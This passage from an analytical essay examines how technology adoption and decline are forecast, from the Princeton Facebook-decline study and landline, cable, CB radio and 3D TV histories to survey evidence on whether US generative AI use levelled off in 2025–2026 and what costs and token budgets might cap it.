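Searches were a poor measure of use. HuffPost pointed out that many people reached Facebook through a bookmark or a mobile app, so someone who switched from searching for the site to opening the app would have looked like a lost user. Searches also jumped by about 20% in one week of October 2012. Cannarella and Spechler attributed this to a change in Google's algorithm and multiplied every later reading by 0.804. The decline they extrapolated appears only in those adjusted readings. They acknowledge that the data through 2012 would also fit a Facebook that stayed the same size forever.

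The model could not have produced that result by itself, since it makes every network shrink eventually. As Cannarella and Spechler say, as long as one person is outside the network and opposed to it, the number of such people (R) can only grow. The data could therefore affect only the date of the decline, and did so weakly. In the best fit, about two in a million people were opposed to Facebook at the start. In curves that fitted almost as well, the share ranged from one in a billion to four in ten thousand.

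*Analysis of Infectious-Recovery Epidemic Models for Membership Dynamics of Online Social Networks* (2016) shows that reasonable changes to the model dramatically affect its long-run result. It also describes a study by Tanaka and colleagues, who applied the model to Japan, where Facebook was taking users from a local network called Mixi. Their version counted people who had left Mixi as Facebook users, so it included the reason they left.

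Within days, three Facebook data scientists, Mike Develin, Lada Adamic and Sean Taylor, replied with a mock study called "Debunking Princeton". Language Log's *The pending demise of Facebook (and Princeton)* reproduces much of it. They found that Princeton's share of results in Google Scholar was falling and that searches for a university correlated with its enrolment. From this they projected that Princeton would have half its students by 2018 and none by 2021. Searches for "air" were also falling, from which they projected that the planet would have no air left by 2060. The Register's *Facebook debunks Princeton's STUDY OF DOOM in epic comeback* (2014) quotes them saying that they didn't really believe any of this.

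The joke is a good argument against extrapolating searches, but not against the rest of the forecast. People often search for a website in order to use it, so searches for a website are a better measure of its use than searches for air are of breathing. Will Oremus made a more damaging objection in Slate, that the study had assumed its own conclusion that Facebook was like MySpace.

### Forecasting a decline that has already begun

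Forecasters do better once a decline is well under way. *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies* (MacRae, 2018) compared several methods on 25 technologies that were losing ground to newer ones. Of four growth models fitted to the falling data, the logistic and Bass models did best, but over short horizons a straight line through the last three data points did as well or better. An average of the 25 past declines also matched the best growth models. So did the pooled guesses of an online panel of British managers with forecasting experience, when they saw the figures in a table instead of a graph.

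These results don't help anyone predict a decline before it starts, because the managers saw each technology's record until its share had fallen to about half, and MacRae chose technologies already known to have been replaced. The logistic model also tended to overestimate the fall, by about two percentage points of market share one period ahead and four or five points by the fourth period.

Evidence of declines is scarce too. MacRae found only about 250 data series that included any decline, and most were too incomplete to use. One explanation is that researchers and statisticians count a technology while it is new and exciting and lose interest when people stop using it, which Rogers called pro-innovation bias.

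### Four technologies that people gave up

Landline telephones, cable television, citizens band (CB) radio and 3D television all lost most of their American users or buyers. People replaced the first two with something better and became disenchanted with the last two. The figures are approximate, and they use different measures because nobody counted all four in the same way.

| Technology | High point | Later | What people turned to |
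|---|---|---|---|
| Landline telephone | Over 90% of homes, around 2000 | About a quarter of homes, 2023 | Mobile phones |
| Cable television | About two-thirds of homes with a television, 2001 | About three in ten, 2023 | Satellite, then streaming |
| CB radio | About ten million sets sold, 1976 | No good count after 1983 | Mostly nothing |
| 3D television | 23% of televisions sold, 2012 | 8% in 2016, then almost none | Ordinary television |

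In 2000, nearly every US home had a landline, as it had for decades, and landline figures alone would have suggested one of the most secure plateaus of any technology. The signs of decline were in the figures for mobile phones and in the small number of homes that had only a mobile. The National Center for Health Statistics, a US government agency that surveys people's health, began tracking mobile-only homes in 2003, when they were a few percent of all homes and young adults and renters were over-represented among them. They passed half of all homes at the end of 2016. For most of that time, the typical home had both kinds of phone. This made the landline look safer than it was, because families that had stopped using their landline but still paid for it were counted as having one.

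Cable television lost customers first to satellite and then to streaming. The Bass fit by Libai and colleagues in the previous section used data up to 2004 and gave a ceiling of 74.7 million subscribers, but by the industry's count subscriptions had already peaked at about 67 million in 2001, because viewers were moving to satellite. Cable and satellite together continued to grow, reaching almost nine in ten homes with a television by about 2010. Netflix began streaming in 2007, but people added it to their existing television package for several years before many of them cancelled the package. By 2023 only about two-thirds of homes still paid for a traditional television package. A forecaster in 2007 could have named streaming as the likely replacement but would have struggled to say when it would start to reduce subscriptions.

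CB radio lets people talk over short distances without a telephone. American truck drivers took it up during the 1973 oil crisis, partly to tell each other where to find fuel and where the police were checking speeds. It then became a craze, and at its height the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator, received more than half a million licence applications a month. By the end of the decade the craze was over and several manufacturers had failed.

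One early sign was crowding, which led the FCC to raise the number of channels from 23 to 40 at the start of 1977. Beyond a certain point, each new CB user made the radio worse for the others. The Bass model can't represent this, because it assumes that more users always bring in more buyers. It was much harder to see how many people had stopped using their radios, because licences lasted five years and the FCC's total still included people who had stopped. The only regular count ended when the FCC dropped the licence requirement in 1983.

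Viewing of 3D television fell before sales of the sets did. Manufacturers began to sell the sets widely in 2010, and by 2012 almost a quarter of televisions sold in the United States had the feature, according to the market research company NPD. Many buyers had chosen a good television that happened to include it. In Britain, the BBC estimated that about half of the 1.5 million homes with a 3D set watched the opening ceremony of the 2012 Olympics in 3D, but that around 5% watched its 3D programmes that Christmas. In 2013 the BBC suspended 3D production and the American sports network ESPN closed its 3D channel. LG and Sony, the last big manufacturers to offer the feature, dropped it in 2017.

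These signs are easier to recognise in hindsight, and looking only at technologies that collapsed makes them seem more reliable than they are. Television was as obvious a rival to radio as the mobile phone was to the landline, yet about nine in ten American adults still listened to the radio every week in the 2010s. Washing machines and cameras have also had rarely used features for decades, and people have not given up the machines.

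## Has the use of generative AI levelled off so far?

In 2026, nearly nine in ten respondents to a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its business. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, found that 55.9% of the American firms in its payment data paid for AI in September. The US Census Bureau put the share of American firms using AI in early May at 19.8%. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that these figures can all be correct, because they cover different populations and periods and count different things as use.

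None of these figures alone can show whether use has levelled off, because that takes repeated results from the same survey with the same question. Repeated surveys show that use in the United States kept rising through most of 2026. But use looks flat in a few groups, and one good survey found a sharp fall in use at work in August.

### Why the figures are so far apart

McKinsey's figure comes from 1,719 people in 97 countries, 36% of whom work for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. An organisation of that size counts as a user even if only its marketing department uses AI regularly.

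Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 businesses, all of them Ramp customers. Companies that have moved their expenses to newer software probably buy other new software early too. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, overstates the index's findings by saying that more than half of all businesses pay for AI.

Only the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey represents American employers as a whole. Every two weeks the Bureau sends it to 200,000 firms from a pool of 1.2 million, so each firm answers once every twelve weeks, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. Each firm counts equally in the 19.8%, whether it has three employees or thirty thousand, and most American employers are small.

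Counting firms instead of workers greatly lowers the measured rate of AI use. Suppose a town has a hospital with 400 staff and 19 shops with five staff each. If only the hospital uses AI, 5% of the town's employers use it, but they employ 81% of its workers. JBizNews (2026) reports that 18% of American firms used AI in the Census survey between November 2025 and January 2026, or roughly 32% with firms weighted by employment. Surveys of workers give a higher figure: *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the share who used generative AI for work at about 41% in November 2025. Some of them presumably use it without telling their employer, and whoever fills in the Census form for a large company can't know what everyone there is doing.

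Measured use also depends on the period covered. The Census Bureau asks about the past two weeks, Ramp looks for a payment within the month, and McKinsey asks about regular use. A firm that uses a chatbot once a year, to write a job advert, would count as a user in the Census data for only two weeks. Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* (2026) reports that about 65% of Americans use AI at least monthly, 50% at least weekly and 26% daily.

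The figures also depend on what counts as use. Ramp counts a customer as a user in any month when it pays for an AI product, even if nobody opens it. Ramp doesn't count firms whose staff use only free ChatGPT accounts, or firms that rely on AI features built into their other software. None of the three business figures is strictly about generative AI. The Census question, for example, covers AI of any kind and lists machine learning and voice recognition among its examples, so a warehouse with voice-controlled scanners could answer yes without using a chatbot.

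### The plateaus of 2025

Several series stalled or dipped in 2025, and some commentators concluded that AI use had peaked.

The share of Ramp's customers paying for AI fell by 0.1 points in June 2025 and by 0.7 points, to 43.8%, in September, according to Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* (2025). In September, use dropped among small and medium-sized firms, and it fell or stayed flat in every industry except technology and restaurants. *The Number of People Using AI at Work Is Suddenly Falling* (Wilkins, 2025), an article in Futurism, reported that the share had plateaued after reaching around 40%. Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that it had reached 56.8% by October 2026. That is a gain of 13 points in 13 months. The share rose by 0.66 points in September 2026 and by about one point in October, so growth may have slowed slightly but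 has not stopped.

Business use of AI looks closer to a plateau if only OpenAI's customers are counted. The share of Ramp's customers that pay OpenAI was flat in October 2026, at 40.6%, while Anthropic's share rose by 1.1 points to 44.8% and that of SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, rose by 2.2 points to 6.3%. OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of the firms pay for any AI. So at least 28.6% of the firms, or about half of those that pay for AI, must pay both companies.

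The Census survey caused more alarm. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of the Bureau's data showing that AI use among firms with at least 250 employees had peaked at about 14% and then fallen to about 12%, based on a six-survey moving average. Wilkins reported that this was the largest drop since the survey began in 2023. In November, The Economist weighted the Census results by employment and estimated that the share of Americans using AI at work had fallen from 12% to 11%.

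These readings deserved less weight than they got. Firms with 250 or more staff are about 1% of American employers, and reported AI use across all firms was still rising while theirs fell. Allen calculates that use across all firms grew by 68% over the year to September 2025. Changes from one survey to the next are also hard to interpret because the Bureau rotates its sample, so surveys two weeks apart go to different firms.

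Wilkins adds that the share of the largest firms answering no rose from 62.4% in February 2025 to 68.6% in October. Only about 12% were answering yes, so around a fifth must have answered "do not know". The share answering yes had fallen by only about two points from its peak, so most of the six-point rise in noes probably came from respondents who would earlier have said they didn't know, rather than from firms giving up on AI.

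An economist at Stanford University who tracks generative AI at work recorded the steepest fall, from 46% of respondents using it in June 2025 to 37% in September, according to Wilkins. If that were true of the whole country, a fifth of the people using AI at work would have stopped in three months. Other surveys should have picked up a fall that large, but they recorded increases. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* (2025) reports that, in data from the polling firm Gallup, the share of American employees using AI at work rose from 40% to 45% between the second and third quarters. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026), based on a quarterly survey of working-age adults, reports a rise from 35.1% to 37.4% over the same two quarters, and to 40.7% in the next.

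The surveys still disagree. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) compares surveys of use at work. The one by Hartley and colleagues, which appears to be the same Stanford series, shows a decrease, while those by Gallup and by Bick, Blandin and Deming show use rising towards 50%. Since two of these three surveys show a rise and Gallup's sample is larger than most, a general fall in 2025 looks unlikely.

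Gallup also recorded a flat quarter. The share of employees using AI at work rose to 45% in the summer of 2025 and was 46% at the end of the year. But in Kemp (2026), *Which Roles Use AI More Frequently in U.S. Workplaces?*, the share using it at least a few times a week rose by three points to 26% in the same quarter, and daily use rose from 10% to 12%. Gallup counts anyone who uses AI at work even a few times a year as a user, so the total can stay flat while existing users use it much more often, as happened that autumn. By the following February, when Gallup (2026) surveyed 23,717 employees, the total had risen to 50%.

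### The Census Bureau's changing question

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". On 17 November the Bureau began to ask about AI "in any of its business functions" instead. A baker who had a chatbot write an email to a flour supplier could reasonably answer no to the old question but would answer yes to the new one.

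Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 under the old wording of the question. Under the new wording it was about 18%, an increase that required no change in what firms did. Tabarrok also reports that 85% of firms using generative AI named writing or editing documents and emails among their biggest uses, so the old question had left out the most common reason for using the technology.

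Because of the break, the old figures can't be joined to the new ones. Joining them would show adoption nearly doubling within weeks, and a curve fitted through that jump would be worthless. Willison's updated version of the Apollo chart leaves a gap and starts again in early 2026. On that chart, which still averages six surveys at a time, use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% by early October. This rise doesn't prove that the 2025 decline was false, since big firms may have used less AI in making their products while using more of it in their offices, but it is hard to reconcile with big firms giving up on AI.

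Growth under the new wording was slow at first. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that overall use was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. Use rose among firms with 20 or more staff but did not change significantly among smaller ones. It also held fairly steady in most industries, including those with the highest rates, such as the information sector (39.7%) and finance and insurance (33.9%). In retail it was about 14%. Data from those months alone could reasonably have suggested that small firms, and therefore most firms, had reached a plateau.

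They then began to rise. On Willison's chart, which shows six-survey averages, use in early October was 23.3% among firms with one to four employees, 21.1% among those with five to nine and 22.1% among those with ten to nineteen. In May, the Bureau had put use among firms with four or fewer employees below 20%. The chart gives no national total, but about nine in ten American employers have fewer than 20 staff, so the average for all firms must be about 23%. The latest single survey was probably a little higher, because an average lags behind a rising series.

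That result is close to what firms had expected. In the same six months to May, between 20% and 23% of them told the Bureau that they expected to be using AI within half a year. But in a survey of senior executives in seven countries, conducted between May and July 2026 and reported by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, firms in most of those countries forecast a decrease in generative AI use over the next three years. American, British and German firms forecast the largest decreases. The same firms expected to use more AI of other kinds, especially machine learning for data processing, robotics and autonomous vehicles, and on balance 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some. They may expect newer systems to replace today's text generators, in which case generative AI use would fall but AI use as a whole would not.

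The Bureau has since changed the question again. Because of Executive Order 14434, which President Trump issued in September 2026, the survey has asked since 19 October whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The figures up to early October predate the change, and the first results under the new name were due on 5 November. Willison hopes that firms won't be confused, since the question gives the old name, but a manager whose staff use a chatbot to tidy up emails might hesitate to call it superintelligence. The list of examples has also changed since the November 2025 wording and now includes marketing, coding and customer service agents, which more firms are likely to recognise in their own work than "natural language processing". The two changes could push answers in opposite directions, so a jump or a drop after mid-October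 2026 may come from the wording.

### Where use looks flat in 2026

AI use has levelled off most clearly among American teachers. Langreo (2026) reports in *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* that educators' use of AI held steady over the past year, according to the research centre of Education Week, a news outlet that covers schools. Gallup found a similar level of use, with 59% of school educators using AI tools last year, according to Brenan (2026) in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*.

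Education Week's surveys had already shown one plateau among teachers. *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms* (Langreo, 2026) reports that 34% used AI in 2023 and 32% in 2024. A year later the figure was 61%, so the flat stretch had not been a ceiling. The current plateau may last longer because it is at a much higher level, with fewer teachers left to persuade, but the earlier one looked just as flat.

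Another survey found no plateau. HMH's *The Educator Confidence Report Findings You Might Have Scrolled Past* (2026) puts use at 80% of educators, up from 67% in 2025 and 10% in 2023. However, HMH publishes school materials and has an interest in teachers' enthusiasm for technology. Its 2023 figure was also less than a third of Education Week's that year, so the two surveys were clearly measuring different things. Education Week and Gallup agree on the level of use, which makes a plateau more likely.

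Generation Z (people now in their teens and twenties) adopted AI early and seems to have nearly stopped adding users. *No, everyone is not using AI for everything* (yegg, 2026) cites Gallup surveys in which 79% of them used AI at least rarely in 2025 and 81% in 2026. (yegg is the pen name of Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo.) Subtracting those who use AI only monthly or every few months leaves 47% using it more often than that in 2025 and 50% in 2026. Both changes are small enough to be sampling error. With four in five already using AI, most of the growth left in this group has to come from existing users using it more.

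yegg argues that the whole country looks much the same, with about a third of Americans using AI actively, a third occasionally and a third never, and that this has hardly shifted in six months to a year. The division into thirds is a fair summary of the surveys, but the claim that little has changed isn't. yegg's own evidence includes Microsoft's usage data, in which a little over 30% of working-age Americans spent at least 90 minutes a month on major AI services, three points more than at the end of 2025. A rise of three points from about 27% is growth of about a tenth, within a few months.

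Some flat figures come from the choice of denominator. Ipsos' *Generative AI use is getting more mainstream in America* reports that frequent use of chatbots was flat, but also that more people were using AI tools and more were using them often. The flat figure covers only people who said they were familiar with AI tools. If 70 people in a hundred are familiar with the tools and half of those use them often, there are 35 frequent users. If another 20 become familiar with them and half of those also use them often, the rate among people familiar with the tools is still 50%, but there are now 45 frequent users.

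Use can still climb very quickly outside the United States. Researchers at the University of Ljubljana (2026) surveyed 1,435 Slovenian residents from a randomly recruited panel in May 2026. They found that 80% of adult internet users used generative AI, up from 51% in 2025, so almost three in five of the previous year's non-users had started. This trend rests on only two readings, and a jump that large would deserve some suspicion even with more. Trust in AI services fell over the same year among both new and existing users, so people can start using AI even as trust falls.

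### The latest readings

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, with a margin of error of 1.6 points, and found that about half used AI chatbots. Illingworth (2026), in *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It*, gives the shares as 49% who had ever used one and 24% who used one daily. That is up substantially from the summer of 2024, but the size of the rise is uncertain because Pew has changed its question. Until 2026 it asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot. That share can flatten but hardly fall, like Rogers's count of everyone who has ever adopted an innovation.

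Only 3% of adults had heard nothing at all about AI, down from 15% in December 2022, according to Pew Research Center. Nearly all of the half who don't use AI have therefore heard of it, so little further growth can come from people finding out that it exists.

Surveys disagree most about heavy use. Edelman (2026), in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports polling by Epoch AI and the research company Ipsos in which the share of adults using AI on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. That increase is far too large to be sampling error. Pew's figure for daily use was 24% in February, about three times Epoch AI's March figure. The gap may arise because people who describe themselves as daily users report fewer days when they have to count them.

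Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), the October wave of what is now a monthly tracker, can't extend that comparison because its highest answer option is "5 or more days", so there is no longer a figure for six days. The tracker should be a good source from now on, because it draws on a randomly recruited panel and its list of services includes one that does not exist, so that Ipsos can remove anyone who claims to use it.

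The AI companies' own user totals, though impressive, are the least useful figures for spotting a plateau. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are spread across the world, so use could be flat among American office workers while it grows in India and Brazil. OpenAI also decides when to publish the count and tends to do so after passing a round number, so a plateau would look like a long gap between announcements.

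The best evidence on how the share of people using AI has changed over time comes from the quarterly surveys by Gallup and by Bick, Blandin and Deming. Gallup asks employees how often they use AI at work. Bick and colleagues ask employed adults aged 18 to 64 whether they use generative AI for their job. Their companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), also covers use outside work and people without jobs.

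| Quarter | Any use, ages 18–64 (Bick and colleagues) | Use at work (Bick and colleagues) | Use at work, a few times a year or more (Gallup) | Use at work, a few times a week or more (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 51.9% | 35.1% | 40% | 19% |
| Summer 2025 | 54.5% | 37.4% | 45% | 23% |
| Autumn 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% | 46% | 26% |
| Winter 2026 | 57.9% | 43.4% | 50% | 28% |
| Spring 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% | 52% | 30% |
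| Summer 2026 | 60.8% | 40.5% | 53% | 32% |

Gallup's spring 2026 figures come from *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026), and its summer figures from *Artificial Intelligence* (Gallup, 2026). Gallup's total rose by four points, then two, then one in the last three quarters, which looks like the top of an S-curve. A logistic curve through the readings for August 2025, February 2026 and August 2026 (45%, 50% and 53%) has a ceiling of about 57%. If the last reading had been 52%, the ceiling would be 53%, while a reading of 54% would put it at 64% and a reading of 55% at 100%. Gallup rounds its figures to whole points, so rounding alone could move the ceiling by several points, and early estimates of a ceiling tend to be too low. Meanwhile, the share using AI at least a few times a week has risen by two points in each of the last three quarters.

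Use also still has a lot of room to grow. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, conclude that use at work is "widespread but shallow". People use generative AI across many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of the workers do. For use to level off at 57%, many people would have to keep declining a tool that colleagues in very similar jobs already use. Whether they will depends on their reasons for declining it, which the next section covers. Firms also have room to use more AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, find that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI little or not at all.

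The August 2026 reading from Bick and colleagues is the best evidence so far that use of generative AI may have fallen. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes their results, puts use at work at 40.5%, down from 45.2% in May. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that people spent 6.3% of all work hours using generative AI in May. By August that share had fallen by about a sixth, to 5.3%. Use for any purpose fell by only one percentage point, so most of the people who stopped using AI for their jobs must have kept using it outside work.

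Chance can explain the small fall but probably not the 4.7-point fall in use at work. The tracker combines nine surveys with over 40,000 respondents in total, or roughly 4,500 in each. If about three-quarters of them have jobs, the margin of error for a change in use at work between two surveys is around 2.5 points, or about three after allowing for weighting. Summer holidays are not a good explanation either, because use at work rose between May and August 2025.

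By contrast, Gallup's total for the same month rose by a point, and its share of frequent users rose by two. Gallup's definition of a user could include someone who gave up AI in June, but that can't account for the rise in frequent use. The surveys' wording also differs, with Gallup asking about AI and Bick and colleagues about generative AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab warns that people may not count AI built into other tools. As employers put more AI into ordinary office software, some workers may stop thinking of what they use as generative AI, and their reported use would then fall even if their actual use didn't change.

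In the same series, use at work fell from 33.3% to 31.0% in late 2024 and then rose for six quarters in a row. The latest drop is twice as large, and it comes at a higher level of use, where a real plateau is more plausible. If the next reading is also near 40%, the evidence for a decline in the United States will be much stronger than the evidence behind the 2025 headlines.

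## What could cap the use of AI?

Growth in AI use could stop because the remaining non-users don't want it, because AI costs more than the worker it would replace, or because employers won't spend more on it. Non-users who don't want AI limit breadth, the number of users. Costs and budgets mainly limit depth, the amount each user uses it, because a firm that finds AI too expensive for one job will usually keep it for others.

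### People who have AI and don't use it

Some workers don't use AI because their employer doesn't provide it. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* excludes them by looking only at organisations that make AI tools available, using Gallup's February 2026 survey. The table shows why some employees at these organisations never use AI and why others use it less than a few times a week.

| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users |
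|---|---|---|
| Prefer their current way of working | 46% | 36% |
| Worry about privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Object to using AI on ethical grounds | 43% | 25% |
| Don't believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

Employees also mentioned fear of being replaced and feeling unprepared, according to Jones (2026), in *Why your employees aren’t using AI*.

Among infrequent users, a quarter object to AI on ethical grounds and 38% worry about privacy, so neither concern reliably keeps people away. Non-users differ from infrequent users most on ethics and on whether AI can help with their work, and Kemp concludes that these are the main barriers to starting. That is plausible, though people who have never tried AI at work may simply be justifying that when they say it wouldn't help.

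Half of American employees didn't use AI in February. If 43% of all these non-users objected on ethical grounds, objectors would make up about a fifth of the workforce. If only they stayed away from AI, use would level off at around 80%. That ceiling would probably be higher, since some objectors would use AI anyway. The logistic curve through Gallup's recent readings has a ceiling of only 57%, so most of the remaining non-users would need another reason not to use AI.

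Employers may be able to change some of those other reasons. Where AI is available, 78% of employees who strongly agree that their manager supports using it are frequent users, compared with 44% of other employees. Kemp treats this support as a cause of use, but managers probably also encourage AI most in jobs where it already helps.

Ford and Ford (2026), in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists*, distinguish people who refuse to use AI from people who haven't started using it yet. In a Census Bureau survey of 7,209 adults, about 57% said someone in their household had used AI in the past two months. Among the non-users who gave a clear answer, 32.4% had actively opted out of AI. That is about 14% of all adults if the other non-users opted out at the same rate, or 11% if none of them did.

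AI use rises strongly with income and education and falls with age, but the share of non-users who have opted out hardly varies with any of these, except that it is lower among people aged 70 or over. Among non-users, women are 7.5 points more likely than men to have opted out. Teleworkers are more likely than others to use AI, but those who don't use it are about 10 points more likely than other non-users to have opted out. Ford and Ford suggest that some teleworkers are rebelling against a threat to their jobs, but this is a guess, because the survey didn't ask people why they opted out.

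Ford and Ford expect awareness campaigns to reach passive non-users but not refusers. They cite Humlum and Vestergaard's 2024 study of 100,000 Danish workers, in which telling people what AI can do changed their beliefs but had little effect on whether they used it. They take this to mean that some non-users have made a deliberate choice. But Humlum and Vestergaard also found that the main barriers were employers' restrictions and the need for training, and a worker whose employer bans ChatGPT can't start using it at work, even after learning what it can do.

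Better models will give people who see no use for AI in their work a reason to start using it, but they won't answer ethical objections, and they may make people who fear for their jobs more hostile to AI. Ethical refusal is therefore the closest thing to a fixed limit on the number of users, and between a tenth and a fifth of people seem to refuse on ethical grounds.

### A forecast that slows without stopping

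In 2025 the market research firm EMARKETER forecast that the number of Americans using generative AI would grow by 9.8% in 2026 but by only 5.8% in 2029, when it would reach about 163 million, or 51% of internet users (Bourne, *GenAI User Forecast 2025*).

The number of users is still growing by almost 6% a year when the forecast ends, so the 51% is not a ceiling. EMARKETER's public summary neither gives a ceiling nor identifies any group that will never use AI. The growth rates do imply a ceiling if they keep shrinking at the same pace. They fall from 9.8% to 5.8% in three years, which is a decline of about 16% a year. A Gompertz curve with that rate of decline would level off at around 220 million users, or almost 70% of internet users.

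EMARKETER has since raised its forecast. Its *GenAI platform growth slows as search, shopping, and at-work uses dominate* puts monthly users at 152.9 million in 2026, 164.9 million in 2027 and 189.3 million by 2030. The new figure for 2027 is already higher than the old one for 2029. If growth in the old forecast slowed smoothly, that forecast had about 133 million users in 2026, so the revision added about 20 million for that year. Fitted ceilings also tend to be revised upwards.

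EMARKETER nevertheless says that saturation seems to be coming faster than expected. It points to slower growth at individual companies, such as Anthropic, whose growth in Claude users it expects to drop from 84.2% in 2026 to 18.2% in 2027. But growth rates that high always fall as a product gets bigger, and EMARKETER's total for all users has gone up.

### When AI costs more than the worker

In February 2026 the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) published a reply to *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a viral scenario about AI displacing workers. Frank Flight wrote the reply, according to Fortune (2026).

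Flight argues that even if AI can rapidly improve itself, businesses won't adopt it as quickly. Replacing office workers would take vastly more computing than AI uses now, and the extra demand would push up the price of computing. Once computing costs more than labour for a given task, employers will keep the worker, which Flight calls "a natural economic boundary".

Suppose an employee costs $60 an hour and takes an hour to write a report. An AI agent can draft the report using 20 million tokens, and the employee then needs 15 minutes to check it, which costs $15. At $1.15 per million tokens, the draft costs $23 and the whole job $38, so the employer saves $22. If the price rose above $2.25 per million tokens, the tokens would cost more than the 45 minutes they save, and the employee would go back to writing the report.

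Cost should limit the use of AI on long jobs first. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Flight, 2026) explains that at each step an AI agent has to process everything it has read and done so far. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 50-step job involves reading about 1.3 million tokens and a 100-step job about 5 million. Doubling the length of a job takes about four times the tokens, while a person would need only about twice the time. Bills rise less steeply because AI companies usually charge less for text that a model has just read, but long jobs still get expensive quickly.

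This boundary limits how much work AI takes over, not how many people use it. An employer who finds an agent too expensive for writing reports may still pay for a chatbot to tidy up emails. Most private use doesn't replace a paid worker. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that Americans get $172 billion a year more in value from generative AI than they pay for it, or over $1,000 per user by EMARKETER's count of users. So cost is unlikely to cap personal use unless companies start charging far more.

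Token prices have fallen since Flight's February note. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that American businesses paid $1.15 per million tokens at the peak in March and $0.68 in September, 41% less. At the September price, the report in the example would cost about $29 instead of $38.

*The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes part of the fall to price cuts, such as OpenAI's 80% cut to its GPT-5.6 Luna model, and part to customers choosing cheaper models. The most advanced models' share of the tokens businesses used fell from 53% in early August to 45% in September. A firm that switches to a cheaper model pays less per token, but it saves money only if that model can do the job without many more attempts. *Elastic Expectations* (Flight, 2026) also argues that the relevant price is the cost of a completed piece of useful work.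 Tokens are a poor guide to that cost. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference in September that she would like business customers to pay for completed work instead, which would make it much easier to compare the cost of AI with wages.

Flight's argument was about the cost of computing, so cheaper tokens alone don't refute it. Flight's August figures on that cost are mixed. The price of renting an H100, an older Nvidia chip, fell 41% from its May peak to a low in June, then rose 20% from that low, which left it well below the peak. The newer B200 cost more to rent than it had in May. Computing has not become generally more expensive, but it still could if use grows faster than companies can build data centres.

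By August, Flight thought that cheaper AI was raising total spending on it. Token prices had fallen by 40% since the end of June, but in July spending per employee rose by 49% among the 1% of Ramp's customers that spend the most per employee. If demand for AI is elastic, meaning that price cuts increase total spending, cheaper tokens could expand its use a lot.

That is thin evidence, because one month's change can mislead. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled*, published in June, put spending in the top group at $7,449 per employee a month. Ramp's first figure for July was about $7,400, so most of the 49% rise probably made up for a drop just before it. In August, spending per employee in the top group fell by 9.7%. Ramp mentions summer holidays as a possible explanation and warns that its figures are volatile because the group is so small. It had already revised July's figure up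 to about $8,000 after more transactions came in.

### Caps on token budgets

Employers can limit AI use even while it costs less than labour. For about a year, many pushed staff to use as many tokens as possible, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. Amazon ranked employees on a leaderboard by token use, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews, according to Landymore's *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (2026). Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that businesses' average monthly spending on tokens grew thirteenfold between January 2025 and January 2026.

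Cost could cap the use of AI. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in about four months, and its president, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to link rising spending on Claude to more value for customers. Ramp also relays a consultant's account of a client that spent half a billion dollars in a month after failing to limit employees' use of Claude.

Uber responded by capping each employee's token spending at $1,500 a month for each tool (张, *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn). Meta and AT&T also limited staff use, and Amazon scrapped its leaderboard (Constantin, 2026, *Tokenminimizing*). Apple lowered its existing cap in November (Tilo, 2026, *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap*).

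Accenture, a consulting firm, seemed to go much further. *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) describes a leaked memo under which Accenture would pay centrally for $29 of Claude per person a month, and anything more would need authorisation and be charged to a project budget. Some staff had been spending up to $1,000 a month. Accenture denied setting a firm limit and said the $29 illustrated one part of how it funds the tool. If so, the policy leaves the people running each project to decide whether more tokens are worth the money, which they can judge better than head office.

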